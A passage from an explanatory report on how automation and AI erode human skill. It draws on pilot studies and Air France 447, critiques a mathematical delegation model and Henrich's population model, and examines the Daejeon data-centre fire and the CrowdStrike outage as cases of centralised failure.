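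The pilots had more trouble with the thinking that automation had taken over. The researchers took away the flight computer, which normally tracks the aircraft along its route, and asked the pilots to navigate by radio beacons. All 16 had learned this thoroughly, but none still practised it. Fifteen tuned the beacon correctly, but pilots missed an assigned altitude in 5 of 32 cases, by an average of 4,686 feet. When they flew an arrival by hand, their altitude errors had averaged under 1,000 feet. Misses this large suggest that the pilots forgot the instruction or misjudged when to act on it, rather than just failing to hold the aircraft steady.

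The researchers also secretly disabled the system that warns of instrument failures, then caused three instruments or sets of instruments to fail. In one test they blocked the speed-sensing system, which made every airspeed reading in the cockpit false. The co-pilots of Air France 447 could not trust their airspeed readings either. The pilots in the study had more frequent and more serious problems recognising such failures than controlling the aircraft. Casner told Inside Science that keeping a mental picture of the flight is "flat-out intellectual work".

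Attention may explain part of the difference. When an experimenter asked the pilots every two minutes or so what they were thinking about, their thoughts were unrelated to the flight 20% of the time with the autopilot on, compared with 6.9% when they flew by hand without the flight director. How often a pilot's mind wandered during automated flight was associated with how well that pilot navigated and diagnosed failures without the automation. Pilots may practise these skills during automated flight only if they follow what the computer is doing.

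Casner and colleagues describe a 1971 experiment with similar results. Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to proficiency and then kept them from flying for four months. The pilots' hand-eye skills survived, but their memory for procedures and their ability to keep track of the aircraft's position declined significantly. Unlike the 1971 researchers, Casner and colleagues had no earlier test to compare against, so they had to infer a decline from what 16 volunteers remembered of their training. They also told the second pilot in the cockpit, who was working for them, not to point out mistakes, although a real colleague would have.

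Hand-control skills may also be less durable than those results suggest. *Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hörmann, 2016) tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots, both captains and first officers from short-haul and long-haul fleets, on an instrument approach flown by hand without a flight director. The long-haul pilots, who make far fewer landings, flew less precisely. *A flight simulator study to evaluate manual flying skills of airline pilots* (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, 2014), an earlier test of 57 Airbus pilots, also found that practice and training made a significant difference.

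Long-haul schedules give pilots little manual practice, as the crew of Air France 447 illustrate. In the six months before the accident, the co-pilot at the controls had flown 368 hours but made only 16 landings, and the other co-pilot had made nine.

The two sets of findings are compatible. Casner and colleagues counted only errors large enough to matter in operation, and with 16 pilots they could have missed a modest effect of recent practice. Measuring precision in a larger sample detects smaller losses. A pilot can become less precise and still fly safely on an ordinary day. But the fleet comparison covers different pilots at one point in time, so it can't show how far any one pilot had declined or how many landings would restore the lost precision.

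### Recommended in the air, required in the simulator

Bainbridge first suggested letting operators run the process by hand for a short period in every shift, or giving them simulator practice if managers found that laughable. Operators at one plant she knew of switched the process to manual on their own initiative at night, unless managers were present.

In January 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration issued SAFO 13002, a safety alert that encouraged airlines to promote flying by hand when conditions were suitable. Its analysts had found an increase in manual handling errors. In May 2017, SAFO 17007 encouraged airlines to write training and flight policies that would develop and maintain pilots' manual flying skills. A 2022 advisory circular on managing the flight path gave more detailed guidance. None of these documents is legally binding.

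An FAA regulation adopted in 2013 has required US airline pilots since March 2019 to practise certain manual skills in simulators. These include flying by hand at low speed, with unreliable airspeed readings, and on instrument departures and arrivals, as well as recovering from a full stall. This training covers much of what the Air France co-pilots had never done. On ordinary flights, airlines and crews still largely decide how often pilots practise flying by hand. The US Department of Transportation's inspector general reported in 2016 that the FAA was poorly placed even to determine how often they did so.

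One reason to leave airlines some discretion is that pilots made more speed and altitude errors by hand than with the autopilot in the arrivals that Casner and colleagues tested. Practising by hand with passengers on board may therefore reduce accuracy a little in return for skill in a future emergency, and a crowded airport in bad weather is the wrong place for it. Simulator practice keeps those errors off passenger flights, but airlines have to pay for it and take pilots off the schedule. Haslbeck and Hörmann suggest that long-haul crews also fly short-haul routes, where they would make more landings in the course of normal work.

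It is hard to get good evidence that compulsory practice prevents accidents. Accidents like Air France 447 are so rare that a fall in their number over a few years could be due to chance, and regulators have changed aircraft, warnings and training at the same time. The comparison between fleets makes it plausible that more practice improves precision. Researchers can also model compulsory practice mathematically, but the result depends on the rates of forgetting and relearning they assume.

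The accident shows that pilots can complete required practice and still be unprepared for the real event. Both co-pilots had done an unreliable-airspeed exercise in a simulator within the previous six months, one in December 2008 and the other in February 2009. They knew in advance what would happen in the exercise, and it did not produce the stream of failure messages they later faced over the Atlantic. BEA concluded that they had not connected the real event with the one they had rehearsed. It recommended that European regulators require regular manual exercises at high altitude and build surprise into training. Air France had already added a session in the summer of 2009 that included high-altitude flight without the normal protections and an approach to a stall.

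Bainbridge pointed out that instructors can't simulate a fault nobody has thought of, so she wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies instead of specific responses. She found it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to supply the intelligence that the instructions lack. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends the point to safety engineering as a whole, which tends to treat variation in how people work as a liability, even though procedures and automation depend on people who can adapt. On this view, simulator sessions that reward only the prescribed response may improve pilots' test results without preparing them any better for a real emergency.

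### The argument from falling accident rates

Flying became far safer over the decades in which airlines automated their cockpits. *Airline safety: Still getting better?* (Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra, 2024) estimates that the worldwide risk of death fell from one per 350,000 passenger boardings in 1968–1977 to one per 13.7 million in 2018–2022, a 39-fold improvement. If autopilots had eroded pilots' skill enough to outweigh everything else that affected safety, the risk should have risen.

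The risk of death per million boardings fell from 2.86 to 0.073, a reduction of about 2.8. If lost manual skill caused half of the remaining deaths, which is a deliberately high guess, it would account for about 0.036 deaths per million boardings. By this rough calculation, automation would have saved more lives than the loss of skill took if it produced only a little over 1% of the reduction.

Flying also became safer because engines became more reliable, forecasts and air traffic control improved, and new instruments warned crews when they were flying towards mountains. The overall safety figures therefore don't show how much of the improvement came from automation. But the case for automation is very strong even if it accounts for only a small share. Passengers could have gained a great deal from it even if pilots lost some skill.

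This is an argument against removing autopilots, which few critics of deskilling want to do. It doesn't show that practice is a waste of money, because an airline can keep the autopilot and still train its pilots to fly without it. A good average safety record also doesn't describe what happens when the autopilot disconnects. Automation had benefited the passengers of Air France 447 on their earlier flights, but on that flight the autopilot disconnected and the crew lost control of the plane.

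### Carrying the lesson over to AI

Aviation could respond to the problem because it already had simulators, licences that lapse, recurrent tests and a regulator with power over all airlines. BEA could state how many landings each pilot had made in the previous 30 days and when each had last trained for a stall or a loss of airspeed. The older co-pilot had flown the outward leg to Rio because he needed recent experience to keep his rating valid. By contrast, few employers whose staff use AI could say when a given employee last did the work without it.

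Writers on AI have begun to describe this risk in general terms. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026) lists "capability erosion" among six recurring risks of working with AI and connects it with a reduced ability to intervene when a system fails. The paper bases its classification on other people's research and leaves future studies to test how the risks interact. Pilots still provide better evidence of what happens when people have to take over from an automated system.

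Some of aviation's methods would be cheap to copy. Bainbridge noted that a very primitive simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a process, and that only fast, accurate reactions need a realistic one. A triage nurse could practise on recorded calls, and a loan officer on old applications with the AI's recommendation hidden. If the findings on pilots apply to other work, these sessions should concentrate on judgement and diagnosis, which faded most in pilots and make up most of what people now delegate to AI models.

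But even an industry with these safeguards can miss a weakness. All three Air France pilots held valid licences and ratings. French authorities carried out about 80 inspections a year at the airline, for some 350,000 flights, and had not found the two co-pilots' weaknesses in manual flying. BEA observed that crews know what inspectors expect and generally behave accordingly.

Many people who use AI can stop work when it fails, but pilots have to keep flying. Bainbridge advised that a process that is simple and cheap to shut down should shut down automatically when it fails, to give people time to work out what happened. A company that uses an AI model to draft reports can wait until the next day, but an emergency call centre has to keep taking calls. Pilots usually face a failure in one aircraft at a time, whereas a central AI service fails for all its users at once.

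## Two mathematical models of skill loss and recovery

The studies of endoscopists and pilots measured skill at only a few moments, so they don't show how it fades and returns over time. A mathematical model can show what recovery would depend on and whether a claim about recovery follows from the assumptions behind it, though it can't replace the missing measurements. The two models discussed here describe different causes of skill loss. In the first, people lose a skill because a machine does too much of their work, while in the second, a community loses a skill because too few people are learning it, even if all of them practise every day.

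### Practice, forgetting and delegation

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, a preprint from Kyungpook National University in South Korea, describe how skill changes when people hand work to an AI system:

dH/dt = a(H + e)(1 − H)(1 − D) − bHD

H is human capability, from 0 (none) to 1 (full competence), and dH/dt is how fast it changes. D is the share of work people delegate, also from 0 to 1. The learning rate is a, and the forgetting rate is b. The small number e is the capacity to relearn from almost nothing, for example through schooling.

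The first term of the equation describes learning. People learn faster if they already know something (H + e), more slowly as they approach mastery (1 − H), and only from the work they still do themselves (1 − D). The second term describes forgetting, which increases with how much skill a person has and the share of work they delegate. With the standard simulation values (a = 0.05, b = 0.03, e = 0.01), someone with a capability of 0.8 who delegates a tenth of the work gains about 0.005 per time step. If the same person delegates six tenths, they lose about 0.011 per time step.

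In a second equation, people delegate more to the AI when its capability, K, exceeds their own, and less when it falls short. They also delegate more when others do. Both effects weaken when hardly anyone delegates or nearly everyone does.

The equations have two stable states: full capability with no delegation, and no capability with full delegation. The first is stable only while K is below 1, but the second is stable however capable the AI is. When K is below 1, people's starting capability and delegation determine which state they reach. For example, if K is 0.9, someone with a capability of 0.95 who delegates 2% of the work will delegate less and less and keep the skill. Someone with a capability of 0.8 who delegates 10% will delegate more and more until the skill is gone.

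### The threshold at 0.85

Park and colleagues also simulated 100 people for 200 steps at many values of K, with skill and delegation following these rules plus some random variation. Average capability ended above 0.80 when K was below 0.80. It ended at 0.594 when K was 0.85, at 0.162 when K was 0.90 and at 0.045 when K was 0.95. They call K of around 0.85 a critical threshold because the drop was steepest there. Their paper's title refers to an old result in ecology that a richer food supply for prey can destabilise both prey and predators.

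This threshold doesn't follow from the equations alone. Without random variation, the state of full capability disappears only when K reaches 1. Park and colleagues explain that chance fluctuations push the simulated people over the dividing line sooner. But those people also began with a capability of about 0.8 and delegated about a tenth of their work, the starting point that led to skill loss in the example above. A population that was more skilled or more reluctant to delegate would have a higher threshold. When Park and colleagues varied their other settings, the threshold moved between about 0.82 and 0.92.

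They estimated K for real systems by dividing AI scores by expert human scores on four tests: general knowledge, programming, the US medical licensing exam and the bar exam. GPT-4 averaged 0.86 in March 2023, just over the threshold, and GPT-4.1 reached 0.96 in April 2025. They capped each ratio at 1, and newer models must be at or very near that cap, where the equations allow only complete dependence. But exam scores don't measure how much of a nurse's or programmer's job an employer can hand over to AI. The simulation's steps also don't correspond to any number of days or years, so the lack of a visible collapse since 2023 neither confirms nor refutes the threshold.

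Park and colleagues concede that existing evidence supports their rates of skill loss but not the threshold or the two stable states. They call the threshold "a model-derived hypothesis rather than an established empirical fact". Their abstract is easier to misread, because there they write that the model "identifies" the threshold.

### Compulsory practice

The simulations also tested remedies, with K fixed at 0.9. The table shows the effect of making people do part of their work without AI. Without such a rule, capability ended at 0.159.

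| Share of work done without AI | Final capability | Compared with no rule |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0.159 | – |
| 10% | 0.218 | +37% |
| 20% | 0.305 | +92% |
| 30% | 0.418 | +163% |
| 40% | 0.528 | +232% |

Park and colleagues emphasise the 20% rule, which amounts to one day a week without AI and preserves "92% more capability". The figure is correct, but both of the capabilities being compared are very low. The 20% rule left capability at 0.305, which is 70% below full competence and 62% below where the simulated people started. Park and colleagues claim in their introduction that such a rule would preserve the majority of human capability, but their simulation contradicts this, since only the 40% rule kept more than half.

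How much practice is enough depends on how quickly people learn compared with how quickly they forget. By this reference's own calculation from the first equation, if e is negligible, people can keep a skill above zero only if they do more than b/(a + b) of the work themselves. That share is 37.5% with the simulation's rates and about 24% with the rates that Park and colleagues fitted to school test scores. They also estimated forgetting rates from individual studies, assuming a learning rate of 1, and their weekly rate for endoscopists gives 2%. One day of practice a week would therefore be far too little or ten times too much, depending on which of the paper's numbers a hospital used.

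The simulation predicts less skill loss than the equation alone, which would reduce the capability of people who do 20% of the work to below 0.01. One likely reason is that the simulation also includes scope, the share of cognitive tasks that AI can take over, which Park and colleagues set at 70%. They use scope to explain why calculators did no great harm, since they estimate that calculators replace only 1% of cognitive tasks. This explanation is sensible, but scope doesn't appear in the published equations, so readers can't check how much of the result depends on it.

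Random AI outages also helped preserve capability, which ended at 0.127 with no outages and at 0.346 when the AI was unavailable in a quarter of all steps. Park and colleagues conclude that a perfectly reliable AI leaves people most vulnerable in the long run. But the simulation measures only skill, not what happens to patients or passengers during an outage. Outages help because people practise during them, and a scheduled day without AI gives them that practice when someone can supervise.

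In another version of the model, people had two skills and could use the time they saved on one to improve the other, which is the usual argument for letting a skill go. The argument held as long as the AI was good at only one of the skills, and total capability rose slightly. Once the AI was good at both, people lost both skills.

### Is the loss irreversible?

Park and colleagues' strongest claim is that once capability is close to zero, even removing the AI can't restore it on any useful timescale, because people need some skill to learn more. They put the recovery time at roughly 1/(ae), which is 100/a when e is 0.01. With a = 0.05, that is 2,000 time units. They add that a society that delegates for a decade would need centuries of practice without AI to recover.

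The following check is this reference's own. If the AI is gone, D is 0 and the forgetting term disappears, leaving dH/dt = a(H + e)(1 − H). The time it takes to get from no capability to one half is then

t = ln((1 + 2e)/e) / (a(1 + e))

When e is 0.01, this comes to about 4.6/a, or 92 units instead of 2,000. When e is 0.25, it is about 1.4/a, or 29 units. The estimate of 1/(ae) is too high because it uses the initial speed of learning, which is the slowest. In the equation, regained skill speeds up further learning, so capability grows almost exponentially until it is well established.

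The paper's sensitivity test is consistent with this check. It gives recovery times of 77.8 units when e is 0.01 and 28.0 when e is 0.25. The equation gives almost exactly these figures if capability starts at 0.01 instead of 0. Reducing e by a factor of 25 therefore makes recovery only about three times as long. The supplement's figure of 2,000 units is a mistake, and the claim of near-irreversibility relies on the same reasoning as that figure.

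Recovery can be faster than the loss, although Park and colleagues described it as orders of magnitude slower. At the simulation's rates, capability takes about 146 time units to fall from 0.8 to 0.01 under complete delegation, and about 105 to climb back once the AI is gone.

Whether 92 units is a long time depends on the unit, and the paper uses three different values of a.

| Where the value is used | a | Unit of time | Time to reach one half (e = 0.01) | Time to reach one half (e = 0.25) |
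|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulations | 0.05 | Not stated | 92 | 29 |
| Fit to school test scores | 0.013 | Apparently years | 352 | 110 |
| Fits to individual studies | 1.0 | Sessions, weeks or months | 4.6 | 1.4 |

The same equation thus gives a recovery time of about a month or of three and a half centuries. The longer figure comes from a forgetting rate of only 0.004. At that rate, people would lose about 4% of their capability over a decade of complete delegation and would need about eight years to regain it, so the longer figure does not support the claim about a decade of delegation.

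In this model, then, low skill alone does not keep people dependent, but very slow learning or continued delegation does. Continued delegation is a real danger, because people with little skill have every reason to go on using a capable AI. If the AI comes back before their own capability exceeds K, delegation starts to grow again. When K is 0.9, they would have to do without the AI for about 6.7/a, nearly 50% longer than it takes to reach a capability of one half. A society that loses its AI by accident goes through some bad years and recovers, but one that chooses to keep its AI to avoid those years never does. Regulators would therefore need to worry less about whether people can relearn a skill than about whether anyone will make them spend the time to do it.

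### How well the model fits the evidence

Park and colleagues took forgetting rates from studies of education, colonoscopy, navigation and aviation. In each case, they chose b so that the equation reproduced a single observed decline. They acknowledge that any curve with an adjustable rate can fit one point. Some of the conversions are also doubtful. They treat a finding that 38% of pilots failed certain tasks as a 38% loss of capability. And they count the lower test scores of Turkish students who had practised with GPT-4 as forgetting, although those students were learning the material for the first time.

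The model's main test uses mathematics scores from PISA, an international survey of 15-year-olds, for 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. It uses the share of people in each country who use the internet as a proxy for delegation. With three adjustable parameters, the model accounts for 94.6% of the variation in 102 scores. Fitting a separate straight line to each country accounts for 98.1% but uses 30 parameters, and the model scores better on a standard measure that penalises extra parameters.

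This is weak support. Using the internet is not the same as having a machine do one's mathematics, and students had no chatbots for nearly all of these years. Internet use rose almost everywhere, so anything else that changed steadily over the two decades would fit about as well. The average score in OECD countries fell by 28 points, 17 of them between 2018 and 2022, a period that included pandemic school closures. PISA also tests different teenagers each time, so a lower score is not evidence that anyone forgot anything. The equation also needs a starting score for each country. If Park and colleagues took those from the data, much of the close fit reflects only that countries with high scores in 2003 still had fairly high scores later.

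More importantly, the test uses only the first equation. Park and colleagues fed in the delegation figures instead of predicting them, and no country gave up the internet. Even a close fit therefore can't confirm the delegation equation, the threshold or the path of recovery.

### Too few people to learn from

In *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, Henrich (2004) models how a population can lose skills even though nobody stops practising. He wanted to explain why the Aboriginal people of Tasmania had such a simple set of tools when Europeans arrived. Rising seas had cut the island off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. By the eighteenth century, Tasmanians used about 24 kinds of tool, while people across the strait had almost all of these and hundreds more. Between 7,000 and 4,000 years ago, the number of stone tools for every bone tool at one site rose from three to 15.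 Bone tools disappeared about 3,500 years ago. Henrich thinks that Tasmanians probably also lost warm clothing and fishing, though some archaeologists doubt that they ever fished.

In his model, each new group of learners tries to copy the best practitioner alive. Most fall short, because a complex skill is hard to pick up by watching. A few do better than their teacher, through luck or experiment, and the best of them becomes the teacher of the next group. The average skill of the community changes in each round by

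−A + B(0.577 + ln N)

A is how far a typical learner falls short of the person they copy, and B is how widely learners' results vary. N is the number of learners who can observe and copy the best practitioner, and ln N is its natural logarithm. The constant 0.577 comes from the statistics of extreme values. The more learners there are, the better the best of them is likely to be, so a large group can make up for copying errors that a small group can't.

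Suppose A is 7 and B is 1. Gains and losses then balance at about 616 learners. A community of 1,000 gains 0.48 in each round, while a community of 300 loses 0.72. The break-even point depends heavily on how hard the skill is to copy. If A is 6, it drops to about 227 learners, and if A is 8, it rises to nearly 1,700. This explains how a community could lose its hardest skills while it kept or improved the simple ones. Tasmanian stone tools did improve somewhat.

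Henrich estimated that Tasmania had 800 to 1,000 learners for a given craft. A gifted person could reinvent a lost technique, but it would decay again within a few generations because too few people could learn it well. Recovery requires a larger or better-connected group. Henrich mentions islands in Oceania where people forgot how to build seagoing canoes. People in the Banks Islands had begun to recover the skill by the middle of the nineteenth century, though their canoes were cruder than the old ones. He admits that the historical reports are too thin to favour any one explanation.

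### What the critics dispute

Read (2006), in *Tasmanian Knowledge and Skill*, argues that the Tasmanians had lost nothing they needed, since their tools were sufficient for their tasks. In Read's view, people more often drop a skill because they have changed how they get food or which technology they use. Read also separates knowing how to do a task from the physical skill of doing it, and considers the time people must spend learning.

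Henrich replied in *Understanding Cultural Evolutionary Models* (2006) that his model covers knowledge as well as physical technique, and that either can hold a community back. The model assumes that learners can always find and copy the single best practitioner. Henrich agreed that nobody can, but called the assumption conservative because if people can copy only the best person nearby, the effective number of learners is smaller and losses are more likely.

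This reply doesn't cover people who aren't trying to copy the best. *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (Vaesen, Collard and colleagues, 2016) reports simulations of other ways of learning. In these, population size makes no difference to skill when learners copy the majority or only their parents, and it matters only within a certain range when they copy someone at random. Henrich had shown that his break-even point stays the same if most people learn from their parents, as long as some still learn from the best.

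Vaesen and colleagues also dispute the facts. Bone points are the only tools Tasmanians are known to have given up, and making one took little more than breaking a bone and rubbing it on a rough surface. Tasmanians went on making baskets, bark canoes and waterproof shelters, which are harder to make and should have been lost first if the theory were right.

Evidence from other societies is mixed. Kline and Boyd found in *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* that islands with small populations had less complicated tools. But Vaesen and colleagues counted eight studies that also considered another explanation, and only two of them found an effect of population size. Several of the others found that the riskiness of the environment mattered instead. The model is a doubtful account of Tasmania, but the mechanism might still operate where learners do seek out the best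 teacher and the skill is hard to copy.

### A profession with fewer members

Nobody has tested Henrich's model on a profession that AI has shrunk, so this is only an illustration. Suppose a country has 1,000 nurses who do triage by telephone, with A at 7 and B at 1 as before. AI services take over most of the calls, leaving 300 nurses who still take calls all day. In the model of Park and colleagues, these nurses keep their skill because they delegate nothing, but in Henrich's model each new intake is less skilled on average than the one before.

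The remedies also differ. Requiring nurses to work one day a week without AI would not help a group that already works without it, but contact with more colleagues would. Four countries with 300 nurses each would all lose skill separately, but if all 1,200 nurses could learn from the best among them, their average skill would rise by 0.67 each round. Hiring more nurses also works, but slowly. A group of 300 would lose 3.6 in average skill over five intakes, and after growing to 1,000 it would need seven or eight more intakes to recover.

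The critics' objections apply to nurses at least as strongly as to toolmakers. A trainee nurse usually learns from whoever is on shift or from a shared protocol, and seldom from the best triage nurse in the country. Vaesen and colleagues point out that people can make up for a shortage of gifted teachers by practising more. They also note that specialisation reduces the number of people who learn a task but gives each of them more time for it, which tends to make skills more complex. Three hundred nurses who handle only the hardest calls might become better than the thousand were.

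### Written records, recordings and AI tutors

Tasmanians passed on their skills through demonstration, speech, song and dance. A modern profession can also use written records, recordings of its best members at work and perhaps AI tutors. Neither paper tests the effect of these aids, but the equations suggest where each would help.

In the model of Park and colleagues, written records would mainly raise e, the capacity to start again from almost nothing. They recommend keeping e above about 0.10 through documentation, training programmes and apprenticeships. Raising it from 0.01 to 0.10 cuts the time needed to reach half capability from 4.6/a to 2.3/a. A tutor that doubled the learning rate, a, would have almost exactly the same effect. Improving teaching may therefore be the better option, since doubling the learning rate seems easier than improving records tenfold. But the equation multiplies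 all learning by the share of work that people do themselves, so neither records nor tutors have any effect if people delegate everything.

Records could matter more in Henrich's model, where a skill decays because each group can learn only from the best person still alive. A recording keeps an earlier, better practitioner available. If new nurses could learn as well from the recording as from that person, they would reach the same average skill however few there were, and the decline would stop. A good manual could also reduce A, the amount by which learners fall short. For the 300 nurses, lowering A from 7 to 6 would turn a loss of 0.72 into a gain of 0.28.

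How well a record teaches a skill depends on what it leaves out. A protocol can list the questions to ask about chest pain, but it may not convey how an experienced nurse hears that a caller is playing down the symptoms. Henrich's reply to Read argues that learners who see an expert use a different wood from the one the expert recommends will tend to copy the action rather than follow the advice. This is a related reason to prefer recordings to instructions. Recordings of real calls would preserve such details, including those that experts don't know they rely on.

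An AI tutor could reduce A further by correcting each learner's mistakes. It might also make everyone work in the same way, which would reduce B and so the chance that somebody finds a better method. If a tutor lowered A from 7 to 5 but B from 1 to 0.7, the break-even point would rise from 616 learners to about 710. Tutors can also end up doing the learner's work. In the Turkish experiment, even the tutor that gave only hints did not raise students' test scores. That experiment tested students learning material for the first time, and nobody has shown that a tutor speeds up the recovery of a lost skill.

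The tutor also has to be available when people need it. A clinic that plans to leave its AI triage service could use a tutor to retrain its staff for months beforehand. If the service fails without warning, a tutor that runs in the same data centre fails with it, and the clinic has only the manuals and recordings it kept on site.

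## The Daejeon data-centre fire: when a central system fails

The equations of skill loss leave out the immediate effect of an outage on the people who need the service. South Korea had such an outage after a lithium-ion battery caught fire on the evening of 26 September 2025 at a Daejeon data centre of the National Information Resources Service, which runs computers for much of the national government. Hundreds of public systems stopped, and full recovery took 95 days. These were databases, websites and file stores, not AI systems. The fire is still good evidence about the third step of the argument, because offices across the country lost the same central system at the same moment and had to find another way to work.

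### Contractors, batteries and missing backups

The fire broke out while contractors were moving the servers' backup batteries. South Korea's state auditor, the Board of Audit and Inspection, published its findings a year later. According to The Korea Times' *Subcontracting to unlicensed firms blamed for last year's data center fire* (2026), the original contractor had hired another company, which handed the work to two unlicensed firms. The auditors thought the likely cause was that the workers had not cut all power to the battery racks or properly insulated the cable ends, according to Segye Ilbo's *“보안구역이라 조사 거부”… 국정자원 화재는 ‘인재(人災)’였다* (2026).

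Managers at the centre knew that outside workers were coming but did not check their licences. An official there had refused a fire inspection because the server rooms were a security zone. (Segye Ilbo dates the decision to inspect to April 2024, while The Korea Times puts it five months before the fire.) Once the batteries were burning, staff raised the alarm but skipped other steps in their manual, such as cutting the power. The centre asked firefighters not to spray water on the equipment.

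The fire directly damaged 96 systems. Operators switched off another 551 to protect them, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Full-Scale Fire Recovery Underway* (2025), bringing the total to 647. Nearly two weeks later, the government corrected the total to 709.

Only 54 of the 709 systems had a disaster recovery system, a second installation that could take over. According to another Korean report on the audit, *차단 없이 작업·매뉴얼은 PC 속에* (Kim Su-jin, 2026), operators used just seven of these after the fire. Of 690 backup facilities, 237 were in the same room as the originals. That protects against common problems like a broken disk or a careless deletion, but not against a fire, which is rare and destroys both copies. The manual for battery fires was on a single PC.

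### What people lost and what they used instead

Citizens lost access to Government24, the main portal for public services, and to post office banking. Both were working again by the morning of 29 September, according to w.media's *South Korea DC fire spotlights need for battery safety, disaster recovery* (2025). Other services took much longer. Visitors could not use their mobile identity cards to enter the government complex in Seoul, according to a notice there. The city of Busan opened its own disaster headquarters on 28 September.

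The clearest record of a substitute for a failed system comes from the Korea Disease Control and Prevention Agency. Doctors normally report infectious diseases through a national information system, which the fire disabled for more than a month. Within hours, the agency turned its public telephone line into a reporting channel for the most dangerous diseases, such as viral haemorrhagic fevers. Within a day, it had built an online form where local health centres entered the essential details of reports they received from doctors by telephone or fax. Hospitals and clinics that track illnesses such as influenza sent weekly spreadsheets.

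The temporary forms worked well. Health centres used them to enter 3,913 cases of the diseases that the agency later compared, about 95% of the 4,098 that the restored system eventually held for the same period. The forms did worse for hepatitis C, with 350 cases instead of 401, probably because laboratories confirmed some cases later. The agency's own staff made the comparison, and they had no figures on how quickly reports arrived, which matters as much as the total in an outbreak.

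The agency's success depended on things the fire had not affected: health workers' knowledge of which diseases to report and what details to give, working telephones, and online forms from Naver and Google. Those two private companies have centralised systems of their own, so the fallback could cover the failure of one central system but not the loss of all of them. Some of the other stopped services had no substitute.

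### Ninety-five days

Three days after the fire, officials expected to need up to a month to restore the 96 damaged systems (Lee, 2025, *Recovery from South Korean data centre fire to take longer than expected*). The table combines figures from The Asia Business Daily's *"We Will Accelerate Recovery"... 858TB of Government Officials' Work Data Lost in Fire* (2025), its later reports *Number of Systems Affected by NIRS Fire Revised to 709* and *Half of NIRS Fire-Disrupted Systems Restored*, and w.media's *South Korea DC fire* (2025). The last row follows from the 95 days the auditors counted.

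| Date in 2025 | Systems running again | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 2 October | 110 of 647 | 17% |
| 9 October | about 193 of 709 | 27% |
| 17 October | 357 of 709 | 50% |
| 23 October | about 450 of 709 | 63% |
| 30 December | all | 100% |

The government prioritised the most important systems, but after three weeks more than a fifth of those in the top grade were still down. Damage alone can't explain the delay. Operators had switched off 551 systems that the fire never reached, but only 357 systems of any kind were running on 17 October, so at least 194 undamaged ones were still off. Undamaged systems still need power, cooling and a network, and technicians had to take equipment apart to clean out the dust.

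The one permanent loss was G-Drive, a shared store where civil servants kept about 858 terabytes of working files. The interior ministry had not backed it up because it was large, slow storage. The ministry declared the data beyond recovery. The Asia Business Daily reports that 125,000 people actually used the store. Its figure of 22.3 trillion printed pages for the files must be wrong, because it would leave fewer than 40 characters per page.

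The Ministry of Personnel Management suffered most because it had followed the central arrangement most closely, reportedly storing all its work on G-Drive instead of on PCs. Officials believed that final reports had survived because another system also held documents for approval. If so, the lost files were mostly drafts, notes and reference material, which are hard to value and often impossible to recreate.

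The centre had put the damage at 59.7 billion won (about $44 million), while the auditors put it at 351.1 billion won, nearly six times as much. The two figures cover different losses, though The Korea Times describes the centre's as an underestimate. According to Segye Ilbo, the centre counted direct damage, while the auditors asked the Korean Association for Public Administration to include costs to society. By the auditors' estimate, more than four-fifths of the harm was indirect. An operator that pays only for its own equipment will therefore spend too little on backups.

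### What an AI service would have in common with G-Drive

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and then reliably achieve them. It argues that people can lose control through disruption alone, without any AI system gaining it. The fire is an example, though no AI was involved. In their terms, an organisation needs to sense what is happening, decide what to do and act on it. The disease agency lost most of its ability to sense and rebuilt it within about a day.

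An AI company's model would probably survive the same fire better than the data in Daejeon did, because a trained model is a set of files that the company can copy to several sites. But running the model for millions of users takes a great many specialised chips, and another site can take over only if it has enough of them idle. A company that keeps its chips busy to save money may therefore be unable to restore its service, even with a perfect copy of the model.

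People who rely on a central AI service would probably be worse off if it failed. South Korean health workers lost a channel for sending information, but they could still recognise measles. If an AI model had been classifying cases for ten years, a telephone line would have been little use to staff who no longer knew what to report. The disease agency's quick recovery is therefore an optimistic guide to what happens when a central AI service stops, and it applies more to services that store and pass on information than to those that make judgements.

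### A hundred offices or one centre

Centralising can still reduce average downtime, so the fire doesn't prove that the government should have left each office to run its own computers. Suppose that a hundred independent offices are each down 2% of the time. Together they lose an average of 730 office-days a year (100 × 365 × 0.02). If one central system that is down 0.2% of the time replaces their separate systems, the average loss falls to 73 office-days.

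The 73 days are harder to cover for than the 730, though. When the offices are independent, about two are down on a typical day, and the other 98 can cover for them by each doing about 2% more work. Ten or more would be down together on roughly one day in 80 years. When the central system is down, all hundred offices are down and none can cover for the others.

Whether this outweighs the lower average depends on how much of a failed office's work its neighbours could have covered. Suppose a day on which none of an office's work gets done counts as a harm of 1. If neighbours can cover 80% of the work, each day of a local failure counts as 0.2, and the yearly total is 146, compared with 73 for the central system. At 90%, the two do equal harm. At 95%, the local total falls to 36.5, half that of the central system. In general, centralising is worse when an office-day lost in a shared failure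 does more than ten times as much harm as one lost alone.

Long outages can also make a central system more harmful than local ones. A system that is down 0.2% of the time could have many short failures or one 95-day failure every 130 years, but people can postpone a passport application for a day more easily than for three months. If each day of an outage does harm in proportion to the outage's total length, local failures last one day, and neighbours can't help, then the central system does less total harm as long as its outages last under ten days. With 95-day outages, it would do more than nine times as much harm as the local systems, even though it would be down for only a tenth as much time.

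The calculation also assumes that local offices fail independently. But a storm can cut the power to twenty of them at once, and all hundred may have bought the same software. Separate offices may then be as exposed as those that share one data centre.

### Many computers, one faulty update

On 19 July 2024, about 8.5 million Windows computers crashed in airports, hospitals, banks and offices around the world. They were in different buildings and belonged to different organisations, but all ran Falcon, a security program from the American company CrowdStrike, which had sent them a faulty update. According to CrowdStrike's later technical analysis, the update made Falcon look for a 21st piece of data when it had only 20. Because Falcon runs in the innermost part of Windows, the error crashed the whole computer.

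Microsoft, which supplied the estimate of 8.5 million, said this was less than 1% of all Windows computers. The effects were large because many of CrowdStrike's customers ran essential services. The American airline Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights. The insurer Parametrix estimated that the 500 largest US companies, other than Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion. That figure comes from a model, not company accounts, and excludes smaller companies and everyone outside the United States.

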